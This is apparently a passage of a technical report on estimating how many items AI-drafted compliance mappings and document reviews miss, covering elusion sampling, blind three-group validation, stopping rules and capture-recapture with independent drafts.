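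### Whether a better method could need fewer checks

An auditor might hope to save effort by choosing each link in light of the previous verdicts, or by stopping early. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari show that such methods can't help much. Their lower bound concerns the number of excluded items, on average, that a method must check to rule out *m* or more missed items when in fact there are none:

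average checks ≥ (1 − β − δ) × *N*₀ / *m*

Here δ is the highest acceptable chance of issuing a certificate when *m* or more items are missing, and β is the chance of failing to issue one when nothing is missing. The bound applies even if the method adapts as it goes and checks every proposal.

The proof again uses two situations that look the same. In the first, no link in the pool belongs. In the second, *m* links chosen at random do. An auditor who has checked *T* links has at most an *mT*/*N*₀ chance of having checked any of those *m*. If the auditor has missed them all, every verdict so far is the same as in the first situation, so the auditor issues the certificate, which is false. To keep false certificates rare, the auditor has to check enough links to have a good chance of finding at least one of the *m*.

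In the compliance example, claiming 90% recall requires ruling out 301 or more missed links. After 1,000 checks, the chance of having found any of 301 missed links is at most 15%. With δ at 5% and β at zero, the lower bound is about 6,300 checks. The plain random sample needs about 19,800, so a better method could save at most about two thirds of the work. Saving more would require a smaller pool, a weaker claim or knowledge about where the missed links are.

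### Ways to cut the cost

The most effective way to reduce the number of checks is to shrink the pool with a written rule. If the rule removes 1,500,000 of the excluded links as impossible, for example because a requirement about software can't rest on a building inspection, the pool falls to 497,000. About 4,900 checks that find no good links would then support 90% recall. That claim depends on the rule being right, because the sample can't reveal a good link that the rule removed by mistake.

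*TVR*, the study of links between car requirements, shows that filtering can reduce the checking needed but leave possible links unexamined. The last two of three filtering steps cut 30,598 pairs of requirements to 1,919, and a language model predicted links in 502 of these. The researchers checked all 502 by hand and found 85.5% correct, which measures precision but not recall. To support 90% recall among the 1,919 pairs, they would have needed to check only about 85 of the pairs the model rejected and find no links. To cover the pairs that the last two filters removed as well, they would have needed about 1,800 such checks.

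A company can also stratify the pool, which means dividing it into groups and sampling each separately. It might take its 40 most critical requirements and draw 10,000 excluded links from those alone. If all 10,000 were rightly excluded, at most 58 links are missing for those requirements. A clean sample of 10,000 from the whole pool would allow up to 596 missing links, all of which could belong to the critical requirements. However, sampling only the critical requirements supports no claim about the other 360. It also doesn't improve the lower limit on recall if the critical requirements have a tenth of the accepted links, just as they have a tenth of the pool. That limit is 82% for the critical requirements when only they are sampled, and 82% for all requirements when the whole pool is sampled.

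Near misses, the links that the machine scored just below its cut-off, are worth sampling more heavily because they probably include most of its omissions. Suppose there are 100,000 near misses, and the team checks 10,000 of them and 10,000 of the other 1,897,000 links. Each missed link the team finds must then be weighted by the number of links it represents, which is ten among the near misses and about 190 elsewhere. If the team found twelve missed links among the near misses and one elsewhere, it would estimate 120 + 190 = 310 missed links in total, and more than half of that estimate would come from the one found elsewhere.

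If neither sample contains a missed link, the upper limit on missed links is higher than for a simple random sample of the same size. The 10,000 checks outside the near misses would still allow about 570 missed links there, whereas 20,000 checks spread evenly over the whole pool would allow only 297 in total. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari's method for combining groups is more cautious still. It divides the 5% risk of error between the groups and would allow about 730. Ahmadia and colleagues recommend simple random sampling for most reviews because stratifying complicates both the design and the analysis.

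Near misses are more useful for improving a draft than for certifying it. If the machine missed 1,000 links and 900 of them were among 20,000 near misses, checking all 20,000 would raise recall from 73% to 97%. The team could then freeze the improved mapping and draw its final sample from the remaining links. It would still need about 14,700 checks, with no omissions found, to support a claim of 90% recall, because those links could include many more omissions than expected.

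Software can also estimate how many items were omitted without new checks. Yang and colleagues use a model to give each unread document a probability of being relevant, and add these up to estimate how many relevant documents remain. *Estimating the number of remaining links in traceability recovery* (Falessi, Di Penta and colleagues, 2017) tested related models on requirement links in three datasets from industry and universities. Some models gave accurate estimates, and those using a single variable did better than those combining several.

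These estimates take little effort and can help a team decide when to stop searching. They assume the model's probabilities are right, which Yang and colleagues say is rarely exactly true. In a large pool, even a tiny error matters. If the model gives the excluded links an average probability of 0.01%, it predicts about 200 missed links and a recall of 93%, but if the true share is 0.05%, about 1,000 links were missed and recall is 73%. The team can only find out which is correct by reviewing links from the excluded pool.

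### Sampling whole requirements

An expert can also sample requirements instead of links. For each sampled requirement, they search all 5,000 evidence items without seeing the mapping, then compare what they found with the mapping's links. This is closer to how engineers work, since someone looking for proof that dormant accounts are disabled can go straight to the account records and skip thousands of irrelevant files.

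The zero-finds formula still applies, but each requirement now counts as one item. If 5% of requirements had at least one missing link, the chance that 59 random ones would all be complete is 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. So if the expert finds no omission in 59 random requirements, we can say with 95% confidence that at most 5% have one. Because the standard has only 400 requirements, the exact calculation reduces the required sample to 52.

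Counting links here would be a serious mistake, because the rule of three requires independent draws and the links of one requirement tend to go missing together, for instance when the machine misreads the requirement's wording. Applying the rule to the roughly 295,000 excluded links of the 59 requirements would suggest that the whole mapping lacks at most 20 links. The sample supports a claim that at most 20 requirements have omissions, but each of those could lack one link or fifty. A regulator who cares whether every requirement has its full evidence may find this claim more useful than a recall figure, though it can't be converted into one.

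The test is also strict. A mapping with 99% recall is missing about 27 links. If each missing link belongs to a different requirement, the chance that a sample of 59 requirements would avoid them all is about 1%. A team with a good but imperfect mapping should therefore expect to find omissions, and it may do better to estimate how many requirements have them than to plan for a sample with none.

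The expert can also sample by evidence item, reading each sampled test report once and listing which of the 400 requirements it supports. If 59 randomly chosen items show no omission, the expert can be 95% confident that at most 5% of the 5,000 items, or 250, have a missing link. This would suit long technical reports that take an hour to understand, but it makes it harder to tell which requirements are complete, because the evidence for one requirement may be spread over many items.

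Both designs depend on the expert finding what is there. An expert judging a single link has the requirement and the evidence side by side, but an expert doing a fresh search may never open the right file, and may not notice the omission. Grossman and Cormack cite a 2009 experiment in which most participants believed they had found 51% to 60% of the relevant documents, when the average was 7%.

Veterinary researchers face the same difficulty in showing that a herd is free of disease. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* explains that certainty would require testing every animal with a perfect test. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* describes a method by Cameron and Baldock that allows for tests that miss infected animals or wrongly flag healthy ones.

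Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari correct for misses by dividing the limit by the lowest chance that the expert will recognise an item that belongs. For the sample of 59 requirements, this is the lowest chance that a search will uncover an omission where there is one. If that chance is at least 50%, the limit rises from 5% of requirements to 10%, and if it is at least 20%, to 25%. The correction works only if this minimum holds for every requirement. If the missing evidence exists only in scanned drawings that neither the machine nor the expert can search, the chance of finding it is zero, and a clean sample sets no limit on such omissions.

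## Estimating recall with a blind sample of the whole process

An elusion sample covers only links that the machine did not propose. Calculating recall from it alone therefore means treating all 2,700 accepted links in the compliance example as correct and all 300 rejected ones as wrong. Both assumptions push the figure up, because wrongly accepted links count as finds and wrongly rejected ones are left out of the misses. To correct for these errors, an expert has to check accepted and rejected links too, without knowing which are which.

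### The Broiler Chicken protocol

Lawyers have had a procedure for this since an antitrust case about chicken. Judge Jeffrey Gilbert (2018), in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation*, issued an order on how the parties should search their files and test the results. Maura Grossman, whom the court had appointed as special master to deal with such questions, wrote it. Once a party believes it has found nearly all the relevant documents, it divides its collection into three groups and draws a random sample from each:

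| Group | Sample |
|---|---|
| Accepted: reviewers marked the document relevant | 500 |
| Rejected: reviewers marked the document not relevant | 500 |
| Unreviewed: the software kept the document out of review | 2,000 |

If people read everything, there is no unreviewed group, and the party samples 2,500 rejected documents instead.

The party mixes the 3,000 documents together and gives them to a lawyer who knows the case. This expert may have worked on the original review, but can't see which group a document came from or how anyone marked it before. The party then scales up the expert's verdicts. If the groups contain *A*, *R* and *U* documents, and the expert finds *a*, *r* and *u* relevant ones in the samples, the estimates are:

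- relevant documents found ≈ *A* × *a* / 500
- relevant documents wrongly rejected ≈ *R* × *r* / 500
- relevant documents never reviewed ≈ *U* × *u* / 2,000
- recall ≈ found / (found + wrongly rejected + never reviewed)

Under the order, a recall estimate of 70% to 80% is consistent with an adequate review, but a somewhat lower estimate may also be acceptable and a higher one may not be enough. The parties must also consider how many relevant documents the review missed, and whether these contain anything new and important or mostly repeat what it found. To allow this, the party conducting the review must hand over a table of all 3,000 verdicts and a copy of each relevant document newly found in the sample, unless it is privileged. If many important documents remain, that party resumes the review and tests it again.

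Even a careful review may score only 70% to 80%. Grossman and Cormack explain that equally competent teams disagree about relevance so often that each will accept at most about 70% of the documents the other accepts. A single reviewer measured against an independent expert is therefore unlikely to score much above 70%, even if neither has been careless. A team that used its own verdicts as the standard could score 100%, but the score would be meaningless. Cormack, Grossman and colleagues (2024), in *Unbiased Validation of Technology-Assisted Review for eDiscovery*, complain that litigants often come close to this by using the same review decisions to train the software, decide when to stop the search and validate the result.

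So the 70% figure reflects how much lawyers disagree, and a company should not adopt it as a tolerable level of omission in a compliance mapping. If two experts would agree on 95% of the links, a recall of 70% means the mapping really is missing a lot of evidence. Grossman and Cormack suggest a way to tell disagreement from omission, though they said in 2020 that nobody had yet used it. Two independent teams judge the same sample, one as the standard and the other as a control. If the original review matches the standard as closely as the control team does, it is about as good as having people read everything.

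### How far an elusion sample can mislead

ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, an article by Douglas Forrest for an association of e-discovery specialists, works through an invented case with the order's sample sizes:

| | Accepted | Rejected | Unreviewed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 250,000 | 750,000 | 4,000,000 | 5,000,000 |
| Sample | 500 | 500 | 2,000 | 3,000 |
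| Relevant in the sample | 450 | 200 | 40 | 690 |
| Estimated relevant documents | 225,000 | 300,000 | 80,000 | 605,000 |

With the elusion sample alone, recall is 250,000 / (250,000 + 80,000), or 76%. With all three samples, it is 225,000 / 605,000, or 37%. (Forrest's own table gives the total as 530,000, but the three estimates add up to 605,000, which is the figure he uses to calculate recall.)

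Nearly all of the drop comes from the rejected documents. Correcting only for the 25,000 wrong acceptances would lower recall from 76% to 74%. The example assumes that 40% of what reviewers rejected was relevant, which would be a very bad review. Forrest advises plaintiffs' lawyers, who usually want the other side to search harder, and he chose numbers that make his point strongly. Grossman and Cormack suggest 10% as a plausible figure. Recall would then be 59%, and the elusion sample would still have overstated it by 17 percentage points.

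Real reviews have shown gaps of this size. In 2024, Tom O'Halloran and colleagues, including Grossman and Cormack, compared the two methods on 169,000 documents from a very large Irish lawsuit. Forrest reports five of their results:

| Recall from an elusion sample alone | Recall from all three groups | Overstatement, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 94% | 65% | 29 |
| 91% | 55% | 36 |
| 89% | 69% | 20 |
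| 67% | 42% | 25 |
| 40% | 24% | 16 |

He presents these as examples of overstatement, so they may not be typical of the whole study. The ranking also changes, since the review in the second row was 14 points worse than the one in the third, although it appears better, at 91% to 89%.

The software in that study predates generative AI, so its scores are now mainly of historical interest. Grossman and Cormack were also comparing their own tool with a competitor's. They own the trademark on the method their tool uses, continuous active learning, and according to the abstract in eDiscovery Today's *Three New TAR Articles from Grossman, Cormack & Grant Thornton Ireland* (2024), their tool outperformed the competitor's on every measure. The difference between the two ways of calculating recall doesn't depend on which tool is better.

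In a second paper from the same lawsuit, reviewers worked more slowly and less consistently when they had to sort documents into 55 categories than when they had fewer, broader ones. An expert judging a sample would probably have similar trouble comparing a test report with all 400 requirements at once, so it may be better to ask about one requirement at a time.

### A test of generative AI

In June 2026 the law firm Redgrave published a study comparing a generative AI review with a conventional review of the same 45,004 documents, which came from a public archive on the opioid maker Mallinckrodt. A document was relevant if it contained evidence that someone complied with, violated or recklessly disregarded federal rules on marketing drugs or on controlled substances. A lawyer did the AI review using Relativity's aiR for Review, and 24 people did the conventional review using Relativity's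 older active-learning software. An expert then judged a random sample of 1,000 documents from the whole collection, without seeing the results of either review, and marked 73 as relevant.

Keeling, in *Results Are In*, an account by one of the study's authors, gives the main figures:

| | Generative AI | Team with active learning |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 88% | 64% |
| Precision | 29% | 39% |
| Relevant share of the documents set aside | 1% | 3% |
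| Working time | 18 hours | 1,123 hours |

The active-learning software reported a very different figure for the second review: 100% recall, because an elusion sample of the documents it had never shown to reviewers contained no relevant ones. In a passage quoted by ACEDS, Redgrave explains that the two figures measure different things. The software had sent relevant documents to the reviewers, who marked many of them as not relevant. Because the reviewers had already seen those documents, the elusion sample could not include them. The software also trained on the reviewers' mistakes. The expert's sample implies that the conventional review missed roughly 1,170 relevant documents.

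The study is strong evidence against relying on an elusion sample alone, but its comparison of the two reviews has some weaknesses. Cameron, in *Gen AI TAR*, points out that the comparison depends on one expert, whose judgment changed. After the blind review, the expert looked again at 151 documents that he had marked as not relevant and the AI had marked as relevant. This time he could read the AI's reasons, and he changed ten to relevant and six to borderline. If the ten changes were right, he had missed at least 10 of 83 relevant documents, or 12%.

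Nobody checked whether a similar argument would have made him withdraw any of the 73 documents he had accepted, and no second expert judged whether the AI had corrected him or merely persuaded him. He reread only documents that the AI had flagged, so the new finds could only raise the AI's recall, and any relevant document that both he and the AI had dismissed remained uncounted. Adding all ten new finds would raise the AI's recall from about 64 of 73 to 74 of 83, or 89%. The team's recall would be between 57% and 69%, depending on how many of the ten it had found.

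Several companies involved have an interest in the result. Relativity sells both products, and its *Putting Gen AI to the Test* offers the report to customers as an independent study, under a promise of "a 98% Reduction in Review Hours", without stating who paid for the work. In *Supporting a Data Driven Look at AI Accuracy in Document Review* (2026), Cimplifi, which hosted the data and supplied the human reviewers, describes itself as a neutral participant while recommending AI review to its clients. eDiscovery Today, a trade site that covered the study, discloses in *5 Lessons from an Independent Study of aiR for Review* (2026) that Relativity sponsors it. However, the human reviewers did not know they were in a study, so they had no reason to work differently from usual. Redgrave attributes the 64% to this team and its quality control, and another team might have done better.

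### Confidence intervals for recall

A recall estimate from a sample depends partly on chance, and a confidence interval gives a range that allows for this. A method with 95% confidence produces a range that contains the true recall in at least 95% of possible samples.

In the Redgrave study, the expert read 1,000 documents, but the recall estimates are based on only the 73 relevant ones. The AI had found about 64 of these, which gives an exact 95% interval of roughly 78% to 94%. The team had found 47, which gives an interval of 52% to 75%. The gap between the AI and the team is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, though either recall figure could be off by ten points or so. The intervals account only for sampling error, not for the expert's mistakes, and reading more documents wouldn't lower his error rate.

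With a three-part sample, each group adds its own uncertainty. In Forrest's example, each relevant document in the accepted sample represents 500 documents, each one in the rejected sample represents 1,500, and each one in the unreviewed sample represents 2,000. The samples contained enough relevant documents to keep the errors small, and an approximate 95% interval for the 37% recall estimate is 35% to 40%.

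The same sample sizes would work badly for the compliance mapping. Suppose that 2,430 of the 2,700 accepted links are correct, that reviewers wrongly rejected 60 of the 300 others, and that the excluded pool contains 300 good links. The true recall is 2,430 / 2,790, or 87%. The expert can check all 300 rejected links. But in a sample of 2,000 from the pool, each good link found would add almost 1,000 to the estimated number of good links there. About three times in four, the sample would contain none, and the team would estimate recall at 98%. If it contained any, the estimate would be 70% or lower, so no sample could give an estimate close to 87%.

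A sample of 20,000 from the pool would contain about three good links on average. If it contained exactly three, and 450 of 500 accepted links proved correct, the team would estimate recall at 87%. To get a limit it can rely on, the team can use a method from Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, who calculate a separate limit for each sample and combine them:

lowest recall = lowest number found / (lowest number found + highest number missed)

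If the team allows a 2.5% risk of error for each of the two samples, at least about 2,350 of the accepted links are correct and at most about 875 good links remain in the pool. Adding the 60 wrongly rejected links brings the missed links to 935, which gives a recall of 2,350 / (2,350 + 935), or about 71%. The team could therefore report an estimated recall of 87% and, with 95% confidence, a recall of at least 71%. Almost all of the gap between the two figures arises because the team found only three good links in its sample of the pool.

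A common shortcut for calculating confidence intervals is to assume that sampling errors follow a bell curve. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari cite work by William Webber showing that, for recall, these intervals contain the true value less often than they should. Bill Dimm shows that estimating recall from an elusion sample requires reviewing as many documents as estimating it directly with the same certainty.

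### Testing until a draft passes

These intervals assume that the team tests once. Teams often estimate recall, improve the draft if the estimate is too low, and test again until they reach the target. This makes a false pass more likely, because each test is another chance to reach the target by luck.

Lewis and colleagues show the effect in a simple case where every document in a large collection is relevant and a team wants to find half of them. The team marks ten random documents in advance and stops when its search has found five of them, because its estimated recall is then 50%. The ten marked documents divide the search order into eleven stretches of equal average length, and the fifth marked document comes at the end of the fifth stretch. On average, the team therefore stops after finding only 5/11 of the documents, or about 45%.

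The problem also affects the clean elusion samples in the previous section. A draft that missed 301 links falls just short of 90% recall, and has a 5% chance of passing a test that requires 19,800 sampled links with no omissions. If the team tests five such drafts in turn, each with a fresh sample, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. With ten drafts it is 40%. In its final report, the team would probably mention only the test that the last draft passed.

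A team can prevent this by deciding beforehand how many attempts to allow and dividing the risk among them. With five attempts, each test can be allowed only a 1% chance of passing a draft that falls short, which requires about 30,300 clean checks per attempt instead of 19,800. The Broiler Chicken order provides for repeated validation without this correction. It sets no pass mark, which reduces the temptation to keep retesting, but a party that keeps searching until its estimate looks good enough will still tend to overstate its recall.

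### A stopping rule that allows repeated checks

Lewis and colleagues devised a stopping rule for searches in which people review documents in an order chosen by software. The rule fixes the stopping point in advance, so the team can check its progress as often as it likes.

Before the search, an expert judges a random sample of the collection. Suppose the sample contains 30 relevant documents. The searchers don't know which documents these are and come across them as they work. To be 95% confident of at least 80% recall, the team stops when it has found 28 of the 30.

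The number 28 comes from the binomial distribution. At the point where the search has reached exactly 80% of all relevant documents, each of the 30 has about an 80% chance of being among them. The chance that at least 28 are is

30 × 0.8²⁹ × 0.2 + 435 × 0.8²⁸ × 0.2² + 0.8³⁰ = 4.4%

where 30 and 435 are the numbers of ways to leave out one document and two. The team would stop too early only if this happened, so the risk is below 5%. Stopping at the 27th document would raise the risk to 12%. The search passes the 80% point only once, so checking more often doesn't add to the risk.

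When the team stops under this rule, it has found 28 of the 30 known documents (93%), but it can claim only 80% recall with confidence. If a team stopped at the 24th known document, exactly 80% of them, its recall would be below 80% about 61% of the time.

A larger sample lets the search stop earlier. With 158 known relevant documents, the team stops at the 135th, or 85%. The extra sampling takes time but often saves more, since the last few relevant documents tend to be far apart. In one of the simulated searches, the worst total effort in 100 trials was 14 times as high with 14 known documents as with 30. With only 14 known documents, the search also has to reach every one, so if the expert wrongly marks a single irrelevant document as relevant, reviewers could have to read almost to the end.

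Lewis and colleagues note that the rule also works for a ranked list. In the compliance example, the expert would judge random links until they had found 30 good ones, which would take roughly 20,000 judgments if about 3,000 of the 2,000,000 possible links belong. The team could then rank all the possible links by the machine's score and send reviewers everything down to the 28th of those 30 good links. This would establish only that reviewers saw at least 80% of all the good links. If they correctly accepted 90% of the good links they saw, the finished mapping could contain as few as 72% of the total.

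### When the draft changes

Language models make redrafting easy, so a team may produce several more drafts after its first test. Whether the team can still use the earlier sample depends on what changed.

If the team only adds the missing links that the sample revealed, the earlier limit still holds, because adding them can't cause the mapping to miss anything new. In the previous section, three good links in a sample of 3,000 gave a limit of about 5,150 missed links, and that limit also applies after the three are added.

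A new prompt or model, by contrast, can remove links as well as add them. Suppose a newer model proposes 400 links that the old one missed but omits 200 good ones that the old one proposed. Those 200 were not in the old excluded pool, so the old elusion sample could not have included them. The team could test the new draft against that sample, find a clear improvement and never learn of the loss. The same applies if the software company updates the model and the team reruns the same prompt.

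An elusion sample also provides no information about links to source material added after it was drawn, even if the prompt and model stay the same. If the company uploads another 100 test reports, it adds 40,000 possible links that the sample could not have included.

A random sample of all the possible links, including those the machine proposed, is easier to reuse. The expert's verdict on a link does not depend on which model proposed it, so the team can score a new draft against the old verdicts as long as the sources and the rule for what belongs have not changed. But the team needs a fresh sample if a person or automated tool has used the old results to adjust the prompt.

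Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari describe how to compare several versions with one sample. The team must fix the versions before anyone sees the expert's verdicts, and each version must contain everything in the one before it, as when a team lowers the machine's cut-off score in steps. The team can then calculate limits that hold for all the versions together and choose the version that meets the target with the least work for reviewers.

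### Several filters in a row

If each stage of a drafting system passes on only some of the good items it receives, the recall of the whole process is the product of the recall of each stage. Grossman and Cormack give the example of a keyword search, technology-assisted review (TAR) software and human reviewers that each have 70% recall. Together they find 70% × 70% × 70%, or 34%, of the relevant documents. At 85% each, they find 61%.

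Losses in an AI-drafted mapping compound in the same way. Suppose the search retrieves 90% of the evidence that belongs, 90% of that fits into the text the model can read at once, the model uses 90% of what it reads, and reviewers accept 90% of the resulting good links. The finished mapping then contains about 66% of what it should. To reach 90% overall, the four stages must average more than 97%.

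Multiplying the stages' recall figures is correct only if each figure was measured on the good items that reached that stage. Two filters that each miss 20% of the good items in the whole collection will together keep 80% if they miss the same ones, 64% if their errors are unrelated, and only 60% if they never miss the same one. A recall figure from the supplier of the search software and another from the supplier of the drafting model are therefore not enough to calculate the recall of the two together.

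The Redgrave result needs the same caution. The AI's recall of 88% describes the documents it flagged, and its precision of 29% implies that it flagged roughly 10,000. Keeling expects that people might then review these. If they accepted 70% of the relevant ones, the final recall would be about 62%, slightly below the conventional review's 64%. The study did not measure this step, and the 18 hours do not include it.

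With a blind sample of everything that entered the first stage, the team doesn't have to multiply the recall estimates for each stage. The expert judges random items from the original collection, and the team counts how many of the good ones are in the finished document. The result includes the losses at every stage, but the team still needs separate samples to find out where they occurred.

The Broiler Chicken protocol covers only the documents that remain after keywords or other filters have reduced the collection, and it assumes that this remaining set is complete. If a party's keywords found 70% of the relevant documents and recall under the protocol was then 75%, the party would have found only 53% overall. In their 2020 version of the protocol, Grossman and Cormack added a sample of 1,600 documents that the keywords had excluded. That sample still leaves out files that nobody collected.

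## Independent second drafts and planted omissions

Randomly sampling what the machine left out takes thousands of checks when missing items are rare. A team can instead make a second draft and compare the two, or plant known errors in a draft and count how many the reviewers notice. Both methods take much less work, but each depends on an assumption that random sampling does not need.

### Estimating a total from two drafts

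Ecologists use capture–recapture to estimate how many fish live in a lake. They mark and release one catch, then later take another. If a quarter of the second catch has marks, the marked fish probably make up about a quarter of all the fish in the lake. For documents, each separate search counts as a catch, and an item that both searches find counts as a recapture.

Suppose draft A contains 180 correct items. Draft B, made separately from the same sources, contains 150, and 135 items appear in both. Draft B therefore has 75% of draft A's items. If it also has 75% of everything that belongs in the document, then its 150 items are 75% of the total, and the total is 200. With *n*₁ and *n*₂ items in the two drafts and *m* in both, the general formula is

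estimated total = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

This is the Lincoln–Petersen estimate. It gives draft A a recall of 180 / 200, or 90%, and implies that five items are missing from both drafts:

| | In draft B | Not in draft B |
|---|---|---|
| In draft A | 135 | 45 |
| Not in draft A | 15 | 5 (estimated) |

Nobody has seen the five items. Their number is an estimate calculated from the other three numbers, as 45 × 15 / 135. The calculation assumes that an item in draft A is no more likely than any other to be in draft B.

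Suppose another 100 items belong in the document, but the evidence for them exists only in scanned drawings that neither system can read. The three known counts stay the same, so the team still estimates a total of 200, but the true total is 300 and draft A's recall is 60%. The usual formula for sampling error gives a narrow 95% interval of about 195 to 205, which excludes the true total.

The estimate can also be too low when both systems could find every item but some items are harder to find than others. Suppose 300 items belong in the document, half of them easy to find and half hard, and each search independently finds 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones. Each draft will have about 180 items, with about 135 in both, which gives an estimated total of 240. The team would put each draft's recall at 75% when it is 60%. Nine tenths of the shared items are easy ones, so the overlap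 mostly measures how well the searches find easy items.

Wrong entries have the opposite effect. Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues (2026) measured it in *“Not Used Elsewhere” Is Not “Unused” in a Lean Formalization*, using the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis. For 1,000 of the proof's files, compiled records listed 74,660 cases in which a file used something from another file. The researchers treated this list as complete and compared it with the results of a simple text search, 18% of which were false. The capture–recapture estimate was 22% too high, with a 95% interval of 90,654 to 91,930, because a false match makes one list longer but can't add to the overlap.

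Reviewers therefore have to remove wrong items from both drafts before anyone compares them. If the 15 items found only in draft B all turned out to be wrong, the estimated total would fall to 180 and draft A's estimated recall would rise to 100%. The team also has to recognise when entries in the two drafts refer to the same item. This is easy for compliance links, which pair a numbered requirement with a numbered piece of evidence, but the drafts may describe the same hazard in different words. If the team failed to match ten of the 135 shared items, the estimated total would rise from 200 to 216.

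### Results from software inspections and literature searches

Software engineers have used capture–recapture since the early 1990s to estimate how many defects remain after several inspectors have read a document separately. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) credits Stephen Eick and colleagues with the first such use. Eick's team did not know the true number of defects, so they asked the inspectors whether the estimates seemed plausible. The inspectors thought so, but they could not have known about defects they had all missed.

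Briand and colleagues ran a better test, using results from professionals at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center who had inspected requirements documents with 15 to 29 known defects. The defects were real mistakes from the documents' development, which researchers had put back. Briand and colleagues combined the inspectors' results into teams of two to six and tried six estimators on each team. The estimates tended to be too low, and no estimator was satisfactory for teams of fewer than four. With three inspectors, the best estimator was typically 27% too low. *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, by Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, also reports that unmet assumptions lead to underestimates.

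Briand and colleagues recommend the jackknife estimator, which allows for some defects being harder to find than others. Its simplest form takes the number of different items found and adds (*k* − 1) / *k* times the number that only one of the *k* searches found. Drafts A and B contain 195 different items, 60 of them in only one draft, so the jackknife estimate is 195 + 30 = 225. That would put draft A's recall at 80% instead of 90%, from the same counts.

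Two searches take the least work, so they are the most likely arrangement in practice. El Emam and Laitenberger (2001) simulated this case in *Evaluating capture-recapture models with two inspectors*. They found that an estimator that allows for inspectors of different ability, such as Lincoln–Petersen, led to better decisions than the weak baseline of never repeating an inspection. Thelin and colleagues, in *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, concluded that most of the research had evaluated estimators and that the field still needed experience of using them in practice.

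Medical researchers have applied the same idea to literature searches since at least 1996, when Spoor, Airey and colleagues published *Use of the capture-recapture technique to evaluate the completeness of systematic literature searches*. In a later application to a critical care medicine review, researchers had 38 articles and estimated that 48 were eligible, a recall of 79%. But the 95% interval for the total ran from 39 to 131, so recall could have been anywhere from 29% to 97%. *Capture-recapture method for assessing publication bias* warns that estimates can become unstable when the searches overlap too little.

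The method can work well when the sources of information fail for different reasons. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, used it to count the actions of AI agents that were missing from their logs. The test combined the sender's log, the receiver's log and the final state of the system the agents had changed. Theodoro shut down and restarted the components that forwarded both logs, so that real records went missing. The 95% interval contained the true count in 269 of 277 runs, or 97%. (Theodoro set aside another 23 runs because of problems with their integrity. If all of them count as failures, the rate is 90%.)

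With only the two logs, the interval contained the true count in 10 of the 277 runs. The shutdowns affected both logs at once, so the same actions probably went missing from each. The final state of the system provided evidence that did not depend on the logging components.

Theodoro also simulated smaller violations of the assumptions. In one simulation, the logs lost an additional fifth of the actions that left no trace in the final state. The share of intervals containing the true count fell to 19%, but the intervals barely widened, and nothing else in the output showed that the estimate had failed. Theodoro therefore recommends checking the assumptions by reviewing how the system is built. For AI drafts, that means asking what could hide an item from both searches, such as an unreadable file or a topic absent from a shared template.

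### Whether a second language model is independent

A model from another company is the obvious choice for writing draft B, though it may still repeat some of draft A's mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. In a set of 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In another set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

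These models are now well behind the best, but the link between accuracy and shared errors gives little reason to expect newer models to make more independent errors. Kim and colleagues also found that a model used as a judge overrates models less accurate than itself, because it marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same one. A second model reviewing the first one's draft may do the same.

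The 60% figure is how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. It does not measure shared omissions, because there is only one way to omit an item, so two models that both omit it always match. A more useful measure for omissions is the one defined in *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (2025), which is the number of items both models got wrong as a share of the items at least one got wrong. For drafts A and B, this would be 5 out of 65, or 8%, if the total is 200. If there are 100 more items that neither system can read, it would be 105 out of 165, or 64%. A team can calculate this only on a test collection in which experts have already found the missing items. There seems to be no such published figure for current models drafting compliance mappings or safety cases.

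Two quite different models can also miss the same items because they receive the same material. In the AGN-201M reactor pilot, for example, semantic search could not find passages that had no embedding, and using a different drafting model would not have changed that.

A team may find more omissions by adding a different kind of tool than by adding a second model. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), the security company Snyk compared language models with a scanner it sells, which analyses program code without running it. The scanner's findings were the reference set, so it scored 100% by definition. Measured against those findings, Claude Opus 4.6, since superseded, found every case of ten types of vulnerability and none of four others.

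Such a tool may make the estimate worse, though. Takamatsu and colleagues describe an earlier study that counted citations in mathematics textbooks by searching separately for labels and for names. An author needs only one of the two to cite a result, so the lists overlapped little, which inflated the estimated total. A compliance team would have the same problem if draft A mostly covered policies and draft B system logs. The second draft would supply many missing links, but its small overlap with the first would be a poor guide to how many were still missing.

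### Planted faults in software and luggage

A team can also test its reviewers with faults it already knows about. Around 1970 the computer scientist Gerald Weinberg suggested secretly adding errors to a program to train and motivate the programmers who tested it. He took the idea from radar stations, where fake aircraft on the screen kept operators alert.

In 1972, Harlan Mills used planted faults to estimate how many real ones remain. If testers find 80 of 100 planted faults and also 40 real ones, the estimated number of real faults is 40 × 100 / 80, or 50, which leaves ten to find. This is the Lincoln–Petersen estimate again, with the planted faults as the marked fish. It works only if real faults are as easy to find as planted ones. Briand and colleagues cite an objection from John Musa and colleagues that planted faults are much easier to find.

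Airports use the same idea for security officers who inspect X-ray images of luggage. Real bombs and guns are extremely rare, and people tend to miss rare targets. Threat image projection adds stored images of weapons to the X-rays of passengers' bags and records whether the officer notices. The officers see threats more often and get regular feedback. At many airports, EU rules require an officer whose detection rate falls below a minimum to retrain and pass a test before screening bags again.

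Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, studied an airport where officers noticed 88% of the projected threats. They asked 51 officers to rate 600 of the images. The officers judged about a third of the images unrealistic, either because the threat looked out of place, as when it appeared to cut through the heel of a shoe, or because no terrorist would have hidden it there. The share was 8% for threats projected onto bags and 65% for those projected onto loose items in a tray.

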